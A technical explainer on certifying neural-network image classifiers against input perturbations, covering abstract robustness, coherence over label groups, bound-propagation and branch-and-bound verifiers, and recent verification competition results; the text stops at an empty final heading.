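# Evaluating abstraction-based robustness certification for image classifiers

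## How can a robustness requirement tolerate some wrong labels?

An image classifier, usually a neural network, takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Local robustness, the usual test of its stability, applies to one image at a time. The perturbation set contains the original image and every changed version that the requirement covers. The classifier is locally robust at the image if it gives every member of this set the same label as the original. It fails if even one member gets a different label, no matter which label that is.

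Local robustness is stricter than many uses require. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, describe a mobile robot that steers by road signs. If the classifier labels a slightly altered yield sign as "stop", the robot halts where it only had to give way. If the classifier labels it as a 50 mph limit, the robot may not slow down. Both errors violate local robustness, which does not distinguish between them.

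Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni (2024), in *Adversities in Abstract Interpretation*, developed a theory of robustness that tolerates some wrong labels. They model the error that an analyst will accept as an abstraction, which is a map that deliberately discards some detail. The term comes from abstract interpretation, a method that runs a program on simple descriptions of sets of inputs, where the abstraction usually applies to the computation. In their theory it applies to the classifier's answer, and the map discards the chosen label and keeps only the group to which the label belongs.

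### Label groups and closure operators

Write L for the set of all labels. The device that does the grouping is a closure operator, a function ρ that takes a set of labels S and returns the smallest permitted group that contains S. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, state the three laws that such a function obeys. For sets of labels they read:

- Monotonicity: if S ⊆ T, then ρ(S) ⊆ ρ(T).
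- Extensivity: S ⊆ ρ(S).
- Idempotence: ρ(ρ(S)) = ρ(S).

So adding labels to a set never shrinks its group, the group contains every label in the set, and grouping a second time changes nothing. The permitted groups are the sets that ρ leaves unchanged, its fixpoints, and they determine ρ completely. L, the set of all labels, is always a fixpoint, because extensivity requires ρ(L) to contain L and there are no other labels to add. It means that the label could be anything.

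The laws imply that the intersection of two overlapping groups must also be a group, which is easy to miss when listing groups by hand. Suppose A and B are groups. Since A ∩ B ⊆ A, monotonicity gives ρ(A ∩ B) ⊆ ρ(A) = A, and likewise ρ(A ∩ B) ⊆ B. Hence ρ(A ∩ B) ⊆ A ∩ B. Extensivity gives the opposite inclusion, so ρ leaves A ∩ B unchanged.

The ten labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, fall into six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four vehicles (airplane, car, ship, truck). Suppose an analyst decides that a horse is also a means of transport and adds it to the vehicles. The two groups now share the label "horse", so {horse} must also be a group. Otherwise there would be no smallest group containing "horse", because neither of the two groups contains the other.

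Conversely, any list of groups can be used to define a ρ that obeys the three laws. We add L and all intersections of the groups to the list, then define ρ(S) as the intersection of every group that contains S. If some groups are disjoint, this adds the empty set to the list, which is harmless because a classifier always returns some label.

### Two ways to describe a perturbation

The groups define which answers count as equivalent. A requirement also needs a perturbation set, which Giacobazzi and colleagues allow to be described in two ways. The standard way is quantitative. Given a distance measure on images and a radius ε, the perturbation set of an image x contains every image within ε of x. When the distance is the largest change in any single pixel value, researchers call this set the epsilon-ball.

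Campion and colleagues add a qualitative definition, in which the perturbation set of x contains every input that shares some chosen property with x, with no numerical limit on its distance from x. In their example with computer files, the property is how often each byte occurs, so a file's perturbation set includes every reordering of its bytes, even those that look nothing like the original. For images, the property might be average brightness. With this change, the same definitions also cover problems in language-based security, where a policy specifies which properties of secret data may influence what an outsider sees.

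The definitions below work with either description. P(x) is the perturbation set of x, and f(x) is the label the classifier gives to x.

### Abstract robustness and coherence

Abstract robustness at x requires every changed version to have the same grouped label as the original:

ρ({f(y)}) = ρ({f(x)}) for every y in P(x).

Campion and colleagues attribute this definition to the 2024 theory, where it applies to a chosen set of inputs of interest. Coherence, which Marzari and colleagues restate from the same theory, starts from the set of reached labels, R(x) = {f(y) : y in P(x)}. It requires that these labels together fit in some group smaller than L:

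ρ(R(x)) ≠ L.

(In their version an output is a label paired with its score, the number that the network gives to that label. The formula above keeps the label only.)

Abstract robustness and coherence differ mostly because their formulas apply ρ at different steps. Abstract robustness groups each label separately and then compares the results. Coherence pools the labels first and then groups the pool once. If there are at least two labels and the only groups are the empty set, the single labels and L, both requirements reduce to local robustness.

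Coherence is closely related to adequacy, a concept from program analysis. *How fitting is your abstract domain?*, by Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni, defines an abstraction as "adequate" for a computation when the abstract result stays strictly below a chosen bound. By default the bound is the top element, which excludes nothing. For example, an abstraction might record only the signs of a set of integers, while the program doubles every number. For the input {0, 2, 4, 6, 8}, the abstract result is "zero or positive", which excludes negative integers, so the abstraction is adequate. For {−1, 0, 1}, the result is "any integer", so the abstraction is not adequate.

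Adequacy was introduced to address a weakness in the older criterion of completeness. Completeness requires only that computing on abstract data lose no more information than abstracting the exact result would, so an abstraction that discards all information satisfies it trivially. Abstract robustness has a similar weakness, since every classifier satisfies it when all the labels are in one group. Coherence rules out that grouping because every set of reached labels then has L as its closure.

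### What happens when groups overlap

In the earlier example, horse counts as both an animal and a vehicle. The groups are the six animals, the four vehicles plus horse, the forced group {horse}, L and the empty set. If the classifier labels an image "car" and at least one changed version "horse", and no other label occurs, then the reached labels are {horse, car}. These fit in the vehicle group, which is smaller than L, so the classifier is coherent at this image.

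The classifier is not abstractly robust there. The smallest group containing "car" is the vehicle group, while the smallest group containing "horse" is {horse}. These groups differ, so the requirement fails, even though the analyst put "horse" in the vehicle group to permit this confusion.

The failure arises because abstract robustness always applies ρ to one label at a time, so it depends only on whether two labels have the same smallest group. Having the same smallest group is an equivalence relation, so it partitions the labels into separate classes, even if the analyst designs groups that overlap or nest. In the horse example, the classes are the other five animals, the four vehicles, and horse by itself.

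The problem is worse when the groups form a hierarchy. Suppose the groups are the ten single labels, then {cat, dog}, then all animals and all vehicles, then L. Each label is its own smallest group, so abstract robustness is the same as local robustness and the larger groups have no effect. An analyst who wants to use abstract robustness at several levels of tolerance needs a separate closure operator for each level. Coherence can handle the whole hierarchy at once, because ρ(R(x)) is the lowest group in the hierarchy that contains all the reached labels.

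Coherence is a weaker requirement than abstract robustness, except when a label belongs to no group smaller than L. Suppose abstract robustness holds at x, and let G be the grouped label that all the changed versions share. Every reached label lies in G, so ρ(R(x)) ⊆ G, and if G is smaller than L, the classifier is coherent at x. But suppose the only groups are {cat, dog} and L. Then "frog" and "ship" both have L as their smallest group, so an image whose label changes from "frog" to "ship" satisfies abstract robustness but violates coherence. An image labeled "frog" in every changed version also violates coherence, even though it is locally robust.

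A label may be missing from every group smaller than L by oversight or by choice. Listing each label as a group of its own removes the anomaly for coherence. But an analyst may leave some labels out of the smaller groups so that they count as unacceptable however steadily the network returns them. Marzari and colleagues do this in a toy network with five outputs. Outputs 2, 3 and 5 form the safe group, a larger group adds output 1 as tolerable, and output 4 belongs only to L.

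### When the two requirements coincide

Abstract robustness and coherence are equivalent when the labels are divided into two or more non-overlapping blocks and the only groups are those blocks, L and the empty set. The smallest group containing any label is then its block, so abstract robustness at x requires every reached label to lie in the same block as f(x). Coherence requires all the reached labels to lie in some one block, since the blocks are the only nonempty groups smaller than L. Because x belongs to its own perturbation set, f(x) is itself a reached label, so that block must be the block of f(x).

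Both conditions in that argument are necessary. If there is only one block, it must be L, so every classifier is abstractly robust and none is coherent. The other condition, that the blocks are the only groups of intermediate size, is easier to break by accident. The sign abstraction in Campion and colleagues starts from three blocks of integers (negative, zero, positive) and also admits every union of blocks as a fixpoint. If labels are grouped the same way, with pets, wild animals and vehicles as blocks, an image whose changed versions are classified as "cat" and "deer" reaches two blocks. Their union is still smaller than L, so the image passes coherence but fails abstract robustness. This cannot happen with exactly two blocks, because their union is L.

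The choice between the two requirements makes no difference for a plain split such as animals and vehicles, but it matters a good deal when groups overlap or form a hierarchy. A percentage for such groups is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

### The true label appears in neither formula

Coherence requires only that the reached labels belong to the same group, so an image can pass even if every label is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a cat "truck" and does the same for every changed version. The reached set is {truck}, which fits in the vehicle group, so the image passes. A classifier that did this to every cat in the test set would have a perfect coherence score on cats.

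Local robustness and abstract robustness both compare predictions on changed images with the original prediction, whether or not it was correct. There is a case for this, because stability and accuracy are different properties, and a measure that mixes them makes it hard to see which one failed. However, a coherence score is not the share of images on which the classifier makes only tolerable mistakes. It can include an image of a cat that is consistently labelled a truck, a mistake the groups were meant to exclude.

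There are two repairs. The simpler is to count an image only if the classifier also labels the unchanged version correctly. The true label is then among the reached labels, and coherence guarantees that every other reached label shares a group with it. The alternative is to choose the groups to suit the true label. For pictures of cats, the list might be {cat}, {cat, dog} and L. If the classifier labels every version of a cat picture "truck", the closure is L and the classifier fails. If it labels every version "dog", it passes, because the error is tolerable. The five-output network takes a similar approach, since its nested groups are built around a safe set that the analyst fixed beforehand. This second repair makes coherence a requirement on correctness, so a classifier can no longer pass by being consistently wrong in an unacceptable way.

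### Merging groups can only raise the score

We define the score as the share of test images at which a classifier meets the requirement. We then merge two blocks of a partition into one block, M.

If an image passed the abstract robustness test before the merger, every reached label was in the block of f(x). Labels that shared a block before the merger still share one after it, so the image still passes. If an image passed the coherence test, its reached labels all lay in one block. After the merger they lie in the same block or in M, so the image still passes provided M is smaller than L. No image goes from passing to failing, so neither score can fall. Since the partition into single labels gives local robustness, the score for any grouping into two or more blocks is at least as high as the standard local robustness score.

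The condition on M matters only at the last step, when the analyst merges the two remaining blocks. Abstract robustness then rises to 100% and coherence falls to zero.

For groups that overlap, the two requirements need different versions of the proof. We call ρ′ coarser than ρ if ρ(S) ⊆ ρ′(S) for every set S. Campion and colleagues prove a lemma that applies to abstract robustness, which is that ρ′(ρ(S)) = ρ′(S) if ρ′ is coarser than ρ. One inclusion holds because S ⊆ ρ(S), and the other because ρ(S) ⊆ ρ′(S) and ρ′ is idempotent. If ρ({f(y)}) = ρ({f(x)}), then applying ρ′ to both sides gives ρ′({f(y)}) = ρ′({f(x)}) by the lemma. Abstract robustness under ρ therefore implies abstract robustness under ρ′.

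Coherence requires a different notion of "coarser", in which every old group smaller than L sits inside some new group smaller than L. Any set of reached labels that fits in the old group then also fits in the new one. Under the earlier notion, a coarser operator has fewer groups, and removing a group can leave L as the only one that contains all the reached labels.

Enlarging a group can lower the abstract robustness score, even though it seems to make the requirement more tolerant. If the labels are split cleanly into animals and vehicles, an image whose changed versions are classified as "cat" or "horse" meets both requirements. If "horse" is also added to the vehicles, the image still passes coherence because both labels are still among the animals, but it fails abstract robustness. {horse} is now a group, so "cat" and "horse" no longer have the same smallest group.

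Merging labels into separate groups is guaranteed to raise the score, so a higher score does not by itself show that a network confuses similar things. Ten labels form 45 pairs. A single {cat, dog} group permits confusion within one of those pairs, while a split into six animals and four vehicles permits it within 15 + 6 = 21. Under that split, a classifier whose changed images landed on a second label at random would still look coherent on almost half of them. To show that the network confuses similar things, the rise would have to exceed what arbitrary groups of the same sizes produce.

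Because ρ is monotone, a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove robustness, can work with an over-approximation of the reached labels, meaning a set that contains all of them and perhaps others. If this larger set fits in a tolerated group, then R(x) fits too. Marzari and colleagues call this check abstract coherence.

### Confining adversities

A yes-or-no answer covers only one perturbation radius and one grouping of labels. Giacobazzi and colleagues instead propose characterizing the boundary at which a classifier counts as adequately robust, in terms of the degree of perturbation, the degree of label generalization, or both. They call this confining adversities, by analogy with language-based security.

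A larger epsilon-ball contains every smaller one with the same centre, so the set of reached labels never shrinks as ε increases. If coherence or abstract robustness fails at one radius, it also fails at every larger one. Each image therefore has one threshold radius for a given grouping. At a fixed radius, the tolerance needed for coherence is ρ(R(x)), the smallest permitted group that contains every label the classifier might output.

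Suppose a classifier labels a picture "cat" as long as no pixel changes by more than 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The label "dog" first appears at 3 steps and "truck" at 8. If the analyst permits only single labels, the robustness threshold is 2 steps. Also permitting the group {cat, dog} raises it to 7. Adding a group of all animals doesn't raise it further, because the next label to appear is "truck". An analyst who needs robustness to changes of 5 steps therefore has to accept either label in {cat, dog}, and can decide whether the application can tolerate that.

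When a shared property defines the perturbation, the analyst varies the property, because there is no radius to adjust. A property that retains less information about the image puts more images into the perturbation set, which makes the requirement harder to meet.

### Abstract Lipschitz continuity

Everything so far demands that the grouped label, or the fit within a group, survive the perturbation intact. One could instead let the output property move, as long as it moves in proportion to the input. Campion and colleagues develop this idea from Lipschitz continuity, the condition that a function's output changes by at most k times the change in its input, for some constant k. Their version measures both changes between properties rather than raw values. With η as the closure operator on inputs, ρ as the one on outputs, and a distance δ on each side, abstract Lipschitz continuity with constant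 k requires

δ(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k · δ(η(x), η(y)) for all x and y.

The distance from each element to itself must be zero, but the distances need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality.

Their example is a crude malware detector that counts how often the byte "a" occurs in a file. The input property is the file's bytes without their order, and the distance is the number of single-byte edits. The output property is the band of ten that contains the count (0 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on). One edit changes the count by at most one, so the band shifts by at most one place and its upper end moves by at most 10. The detector therefore satisfies the condition with k = 10. Reordering the file does not change its input property, so the band must not change either. File length would not work as the input property. "aaaaaaaaaa" and "bbbbbbbbbb" have the same length, so their input distance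 would be zero while their bands differ, and no finite k would satisfy the condition.

To compare this with abstract robustness, leave the inputs ungrouped and choose an output distance that is zero only between equal groups. Campion and colleagues prove that abstract Lipschitz continuity with k = 0 then implies abstract robustness at every radius. With k = 0 the right-hand side is zero for any two inputs at finite distance, so their grouped outputs must be equal. (By convention, inputs at infinite distance impose no constraint.)

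Abstract robustness at one fixed radius does not imply the condition with k = 0. The counterexample is a small program that takes a set of integers and collects every value reachable by repeatedly stepping positive numbers down and all others up. The abstraction of its output is "any integer" if the starting set contains a negative number, and "zero or positive" otherwise. The distance between two starting sets is the number of integers that must be added to the range of one to obtain the range of the other. At any radius below 1, neither the range nor the output abstraction can change, so the program is abstractly robust. Yet {0} and {−1, 0} are at distance 1 and give different abstractions, so the condition fails with k = 0, although it holds with k = 1. Abstract robustness at every radius does imply the condition with k = 0, which makes the two equivalent.

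These theorems use a global form of abstract robustness, in which every possible input counts as an input of interest. That form is far too strong for image classifiers. If pixel values vary continuously and distance is the largest change in any pixel, any image can be turned into any other through a chain of steps no longer than ε. Global abstract robustness keeps the grouped label constant along each step, and therefore along the whole chain, so only a classifier that puts every image in the same group can satisfy it. This is true at any positive radius, so for such images, requiring robustness at one radius is equivalent to requiring it at every radius. A positive k does not help, because finitely many groups must be at least some minimum distance apart, and sufficiently short steps cannot cross that distance.

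The original definition avoids the difficulty by applying the requirement only to chosen inputs, such as the images in a test set. Abstract Lipschitz continuity is more useful where the quantities it compares can both vary by degrees, as a network's scores do before it picks a label, or where the inputs are discrete, as files are.

Abstract Lipschitz continuity also covers qualitative perturbations. Two inputs that share the property η are at distance zero after η is applied, so for any finite constant k, their output distance is at most k times zero, which is zero. If the output distance is again positive between different groups, the two inputs must receive the same grouped label. Security researchers call this guarantee abstract non-interference. It is abstract robustness for a perturbation set defined by a shared property.

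## How are the labels that a changed image could receive computed?

Every requirement defined so far depends on R(x), the set of labels that a classifier gives to the members of the perturbation set. Running the classifier on every member is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If each value may move by up to 2 steps in either direction on the 0-to-255 scale, it has up to five options, so the epsilon-ball holds up to 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

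Two methods approximate R(x) without listing the images. An attack searches the perturbation set for images that change the label. Every label it finds belongs to R(x), but it may miss some. A verifier relies on the fact that a network gives every label a score and returns the label with the highest one. It bounds these scores over the whole perturbation set at once, and rules out each label that the bounds show can never have the highest score. The labels that remain are the candidate labels. They include all of R(x), and perhaps others that no image in the set receives.

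### Pushing intervals through a small network

Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which we can think of as two pixels, and two output scores, o0 and o1:

- x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2
- x5 = max(0, x3) and x6 = max(0, x4)
- o0 = x5 + x6 + 0.5 and o1 = 2·x5 − x6 − 1

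The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, ·), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers alternate weighted sums and ReLUs over many layers.

At the input (0.3, 0.4) the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, so the network predicts label 0. Now let each input move by up to 0.3, which puts x1 in [0, 0.6] and x2 in [0.1, 0.7]. Interval propagation replaces every number in the calculation with a range:

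- x3 lies in [0 + 0.1, 0.6 + 0.7] = [0.1, 1.3], and x4 in [0 − 0.7, 0.6 − 0.1] = [−0.7, 0.5].
- The ReLUs turn these into [0.1, 1.3] for x5 and [0, 0.5] for x6.
- o0 therefore lies in [0.6, 2.3], and o1 in [−1.3, 1.6].

Ignoring rounding error in computer arithmetic, each range is sound, meaning that it contains every value the quantity can take. Rotations and other image changes need an extra step first to enclose the changed images in ranges. But the two score ranges overlap. They allow o0 to fall to 0.6 while o1 rises to 1.6, so label 1 remains a candidate.

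### Why bound the difference between two scores?

Those two extremes cannot occur at the same input, because o0 equals 0.6 only if x5 is 0.1, and o1 reaches 1.6 only if x5 is 1.3. Separate ranges do not capture that both scores depend on the same x5.

The remedy is to subtract the formulas before bounding anything:

o0 − o1 = −x5 + 2·x6 + 1.5.

The same intervals for x5 and x6 now give a lower bound of −1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2. The difference is always positive, so label 0 scores higher than label 1 at every input in the set. The bound is exact, since the scores at (0.6, 0.7) are 1.8 and 1.6.

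In general, the minimum of o0 − o1 is at least the minimum of o0 minus the maximum of o1, and it can be much higher because the scores of a network share most of their neurons. In this example, if the inputs may move by r instead of 0.3, comparing separate ranges proves robustness only for r below about 0.13. Bounding the difference proves it for every r up to 0.4, at which point the two scores can tie.

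For a classifier with more than two labels, let y be the label of the original image. For every other label j, the verifier computes a lower bound m_j, over all allowed changes, on the score of y minus the score of j. If m_j is positive, no allowed change can give the image label j. The candidate labels are y and every j whose bound is zero or negative. If y is the only candidate, the verifier has a certificate of local robustness, which is a proof that covers the whole perturbation set and not only the images that an attack has tried. If there are other candidates, it can still check whether all the candidates belong to a tolerated group.

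### Keeping the relations between neurons

Interval propagation also discards relations between values inside the network. The ranges above allow x3 = 1.3 together with x4 = 0.5, but x3 reaches 1.3 only at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.7, where x4 is −0.1. This loss hardly mattered for o0 − o1, but it raises the upper bound on o0 to 2.3, although the true maximum is 1.8.

CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, 2019) keep more information. They give each neuron a range and two linear expressions that bound its value from below and above. The two methods are similar enough that Singh and colleagues treat them as one. Weighted sums are already linear, so the only difficulty is the ReLU, y = max(0, x), with x in [l, u].

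If l is at least zero, then y = x. If u is at most zero, then y = 0. In both cases the ReLU is "stable" and a linear expression describes it exactly. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is undecided, and no single line matches it. The verifier then encloses its graph between two lines. The upper one joins the endpoints of the graph, and the lower one passes through the origin with some slope λ between 0 and 1:

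λ·x ≤ y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

In the small network x3 is always positive, so x5 = x3. The other ReLU is undecided, because x4 lies in [−0.7, 0.5]. With λ = 0 it satisfies

0 ≤ x6 ≤ (5/12)·(x4 + 0.7).

To bound o0 from above, the verifier replaces each neuron with its upper expression and works back to the inputs. This procedure is known as backsubstitution:

o0 ≤ x3 + (5/12)·(x4 + 0.7) + 0.5 = (17/12)·x1 + (7/12)·x2 + 9.5/12.

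The right-hand side is largest at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.7, where it equals 2.05. This improves on 2.3 because x2 enters x3 with a plus sign and x4 with a minus sign, so part of its effect cancels. Interval analysis misses this cancellation because it takes the worst case of each term separately.

To bound the score difference from below, we replace each term that has a minus sign with its upper expression and each term that has a plus sign with its lower one. This gives 1.5 − x1 − x2, which is at least 0.2. Interval bounds had already given the same value, and no sound method can give a higher one. Bounding the scores separately would still fail, because the linear bounds allow o0 to be as low as 0.6 and o1 to be as high as 1.6.

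Any slope λ from 0 to 1 is sound, but the choice can determine whether the proof succeeds. With λ = 1, the difference becomes x1 − 3·x2 + 1.5, which can be as low as −0.6, so the proof fails. A common rule is to choose 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the lines. A later method, α-CROWN, tunes a separate λ for each ReLU by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

Zonotopes are an older way to preserve relations. They represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Here x1 = 0.3 + 0.3·ε1 and x2 = 0.4 + 0.3·ε2, so x4 = −0.1 + 0.3·ε1 − 0.3·ε2, where ε1 and ε2 are noise terms unrelated to the radius epsilon. Addition is exact, and terms with opposite signs cancel. An undecided ReLU adds a new noise term to cover the error. In 2018, a year before DeepPoly, Timon Gehr and colleagues presented AI2, a verifier that used shapes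 of this kind to bring abstract interpretation to image classifiers.

The methods give these bounds on the small network:

| Method | Range of o0 | Range of o1 | Lower bound on o0 − o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 to 2.3 | −1.3 to 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Zonotope | 0.56 to 2.05 | −1.05 to 1.64 | 0.12 |
| Linear bounds | 0.6 to 2.05 | −1.05 to 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Exact values | 0.6 to 1.8 | −0.8 to 1.6 | 0.2 |

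The zonotope does worse than plain intervals on the score difference. Its enclosure of x6 includes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output. More elaborate shapes are therefore not always better, and practical tools often start with those that need less computation. Backsubstitution is the slow part of the linear method. For one neuron, its running time grows with the number of layers and with the square of the number of neurons per layer.

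### Branch and bound

Suppose we add a third label to the network, label 2, whose score is always 2. It has the highest score at the original input, where the other scores are 1.2 and 0.4, and everywhere else in the perturbation set, where o0 never exceeds 1.8 and o1 never exceeds 1.6. The verifier can rule out label 1. But its upper bound on o0 is 2.3 with intervals and 2.05 with linear bounds, both above 2, so label 0 remains a candidate even though no input in the perturbation set receives it.

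Branch and bound removes such false candidates by dividing the problem. One option is to split the undecided ReLU into its two cases:

- If x4 ≤ 0, then x6 = 0, so o0 = x1 + x2 + 0.5, which is at most 1.8.
- If x4 ≥ 0, then x6 = x4, so o0 = 2·x1 + 0.5, which is at most 1.7.

Both bounds are below 2 and the cases cover every input, so label 0 is no longer a candidate. Splitting the inputs also rules out label 0. If we cut the range of x1 at 0.3 and recompute the linear bounds on each part, o0 is at most 1.57 on the lower part and 1.97 on the upper.

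On a real network, one split is rarely enough. The verifier usually begins with a quick attack, then bounds the score difference over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is not positive, it splits the set, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. The search ends when every part has a positive bound, which proves robustness, when the verifier finds a counterexample, which is an image in the set with a different label, or when time runs out.

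If the verifier times out, the labels it has already ruled out stay excluded, and the unresolved ones remain candidates. The candidate set is therefore sound at any moment, though a longer run might shrink it.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving every range once for an image with 3,072 pixel values would produce 2^3072 parts, so tools for image classifiers mostly split ReLUs. Because a ReLU network has finitely many ReLUs, the verifier can eventually fix the sign of every undecided ReLU's input. The network is then linear on each part, so the verifier can compute exact bounds. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it decides every case if it has enough time. Singh and colleagues point out that the problem is undecidable in general for networks with arbitrary nonlinear functions.

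Each split also adds a condition, such as x4 ≤ 0, that can tighten the bounds. β-CROWN uses this condition through a Lagrange multiplier, β. To bound a quantity q from below where x4 ≤ 0, it bounds q + β·x4 instead, for some β ≥ 0. The added term is never positive where the condition holds, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on q. The method then tunes β to make the bound as high as possible. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two kinds of adjustable number, α for the slopes and β for the split conditions.

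Its developers keep looking for ways to search fewer parts. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report an addition, Clip-and-Verify, which removes from a part the regions that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on the rest. On one family of control problems, it reduced problem size and running time by more than half.

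### Depth, the single-neuron barrier and the cost of exactness

The enclosure of an undecided ReLU is loosest at x = 0, where the upper line lies −u·l/(u − l) above the true value. For x4 this gap is about 0.29. Doubling the range to [−1.4, 1.0] doubles the gap. In a deep network, the gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which leaves more ReLUs undecided and makes the gap at each of them larger. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) describe this loss of precision as compounding layer by layer, often until the final bounds are too loose to be conclusive.

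The number of undecided ReLUs is therefore a better guide to difficulty than network size. A method may prove robustness for a large network and fail on a smaller one, depending on the perturbation set and each network's training.

Better lines around each ReLU help only up to a limit called the single-neuron relaxation barrier, which Salman and colleagues identified in 2019 and Roth (2021) explains in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*. Any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape can do no better than the tightest such shape allows. This holds however the method solves the resulting problem, because enclosing the ReLUs separately loses the correlations between neurons in the same layer.

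This barrier affects even the small network. If we know only the range of x4, no line above x6 is tighter than the one DeepPoly uses. At x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.7, x4 equals −0.1, and the line allows x6 = 0.25 although the true value is zero. This gap leads to the bound of 2.05 on o0, which no single-neuron method can lower without splitting.

Multi-neuron methods such as k-ReLU, the subject of Roth's primer, get past the barrier by enclosing several ReLUs together. In the example, x3 + x4 = 2·x1 is at most 1.2, and x3 − x4 = 2·x2 is at most 1.4, so a joint enclosure can exclude the impossible pair x3 = 1.3, x4 = 0.5. The smallest convex shape around all the combinations that occur gives exactly 1.8 as the maximum of o0, because a linear score attains its maximum over such a shape at one of those combinations. Joint enclosure takes more computation, however, because the number of constraints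 needed for a whole layer can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Computing exact answers runs into the same obstacle. Deciding robustness for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and n undecided ReLUs can produce 2^n cases. Roth cites Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, which could need several hours for one input to a network with only 300 hidden neurons. Tools have improved a great deal since then. The annual verification competition still tests them on networks of that size, designed for aircraft collision avoidance. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems on these networks, with less than two minutes allowed for each problem.

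### What current tools can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the competition's latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organizers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property (for images, usually local robustness) and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first. Vibecheck, which its developers created over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

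The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six sets of image problems. "Undecided" covers errors and inconclusive answers as well as timeouts.

| Images and networks | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network of 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 of 200 (11.5%) |
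| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 of 200 (38.5%) |
| ImageNet, VGG16 with 138 million parameters | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, six networks trained for certification | 6 min on average | 27 | 11 | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| German traffic signs, three binarized networks | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 of 45 (20%) |

The residual networks are convolutional networks with shortcut connections, and the larger one for CIFAR-100 is almost a standard ResNet-18, a realistic architecture for small images. The transformers, which use attention layers in place of most convolutions, have only two or three layers and label about 60% of unaltered images correctly. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table and the only one with no undecided problems, but it was tested on only 18 problems, some of which altered only one pixel.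 No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. Those networks round their internal values to +1 or −1, so a tiny change in an input can make a neuron's value jump from one to the other.

These percentages say little about how often a verifier would time out on ordinary test images. The designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets removed images that plain CROWN could prove, to keep the competition hard. What remains does show how much the later techniques add. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, proved none of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. (It also ran without a graphics processor, which accounts for some of the difference.)

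The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer set, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, but ACT's result deserves suspicion. The set's designers had excluded images for which a strong attack succeeded, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers, meaning those that report proofs of false claims. ACT also incurred ten penalties elsewhere for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN incurred one.

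The preparation of the certified-training set gives a better estimate of the timeout rate. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out. The rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between networks and was lowest for the CIFAR-10 networks trained at the largest radius, 8/255, where each pixel may change by up to 8 steps. A likely reason is that their training penalized loose bounds over a larger perturbation set, which makes a network easier to verify but less accurate. These networks label about 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with roughly 84% for those trained at 2/255.

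Even a modest timeout rate can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. The usual measure is verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier certifies. At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network has a verified robust accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of images timed out. A wider version has 60.3%, with 14.3% timed out. Any of the timed-out images might be robust, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower verified accuracy.

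## How are those labels checked against tolerated groups?

Once a verifier has bounded every score over the perturbation set, comparing the result with the analyst's groups takes little extra work. Marzari and colleagues do it in two steps:

1. Discard every label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other label. Call the set of remaining candidate labels K.
2. Find ρ(K), the smallest permitted group that contains K.

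If ρ(K) is smaller than L, no allowed change can move the label outside ρ(K). The verdict is "safe" when K fits in the group that the analyst considers fully acceptable, which for standard robustness is the original label alone. It is "abstract safe" when K fits only in a larger tolerated group. If only L contains K, the result is inconclusive, because K may include labels that no allowed change produces. To show that the classifier is unsafe, the verifier needs an actual image with an unacceptable label.

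The published pseudocode also mistakenly discards a label when the two scores in step 1 are equal. If two labels both have a constant score of 2 and every other label scores lower, they eliminate each other. K is then empty and fits in any group. With a strict comparison, the label with the highest lower bound always survives.

### A network with five outputs

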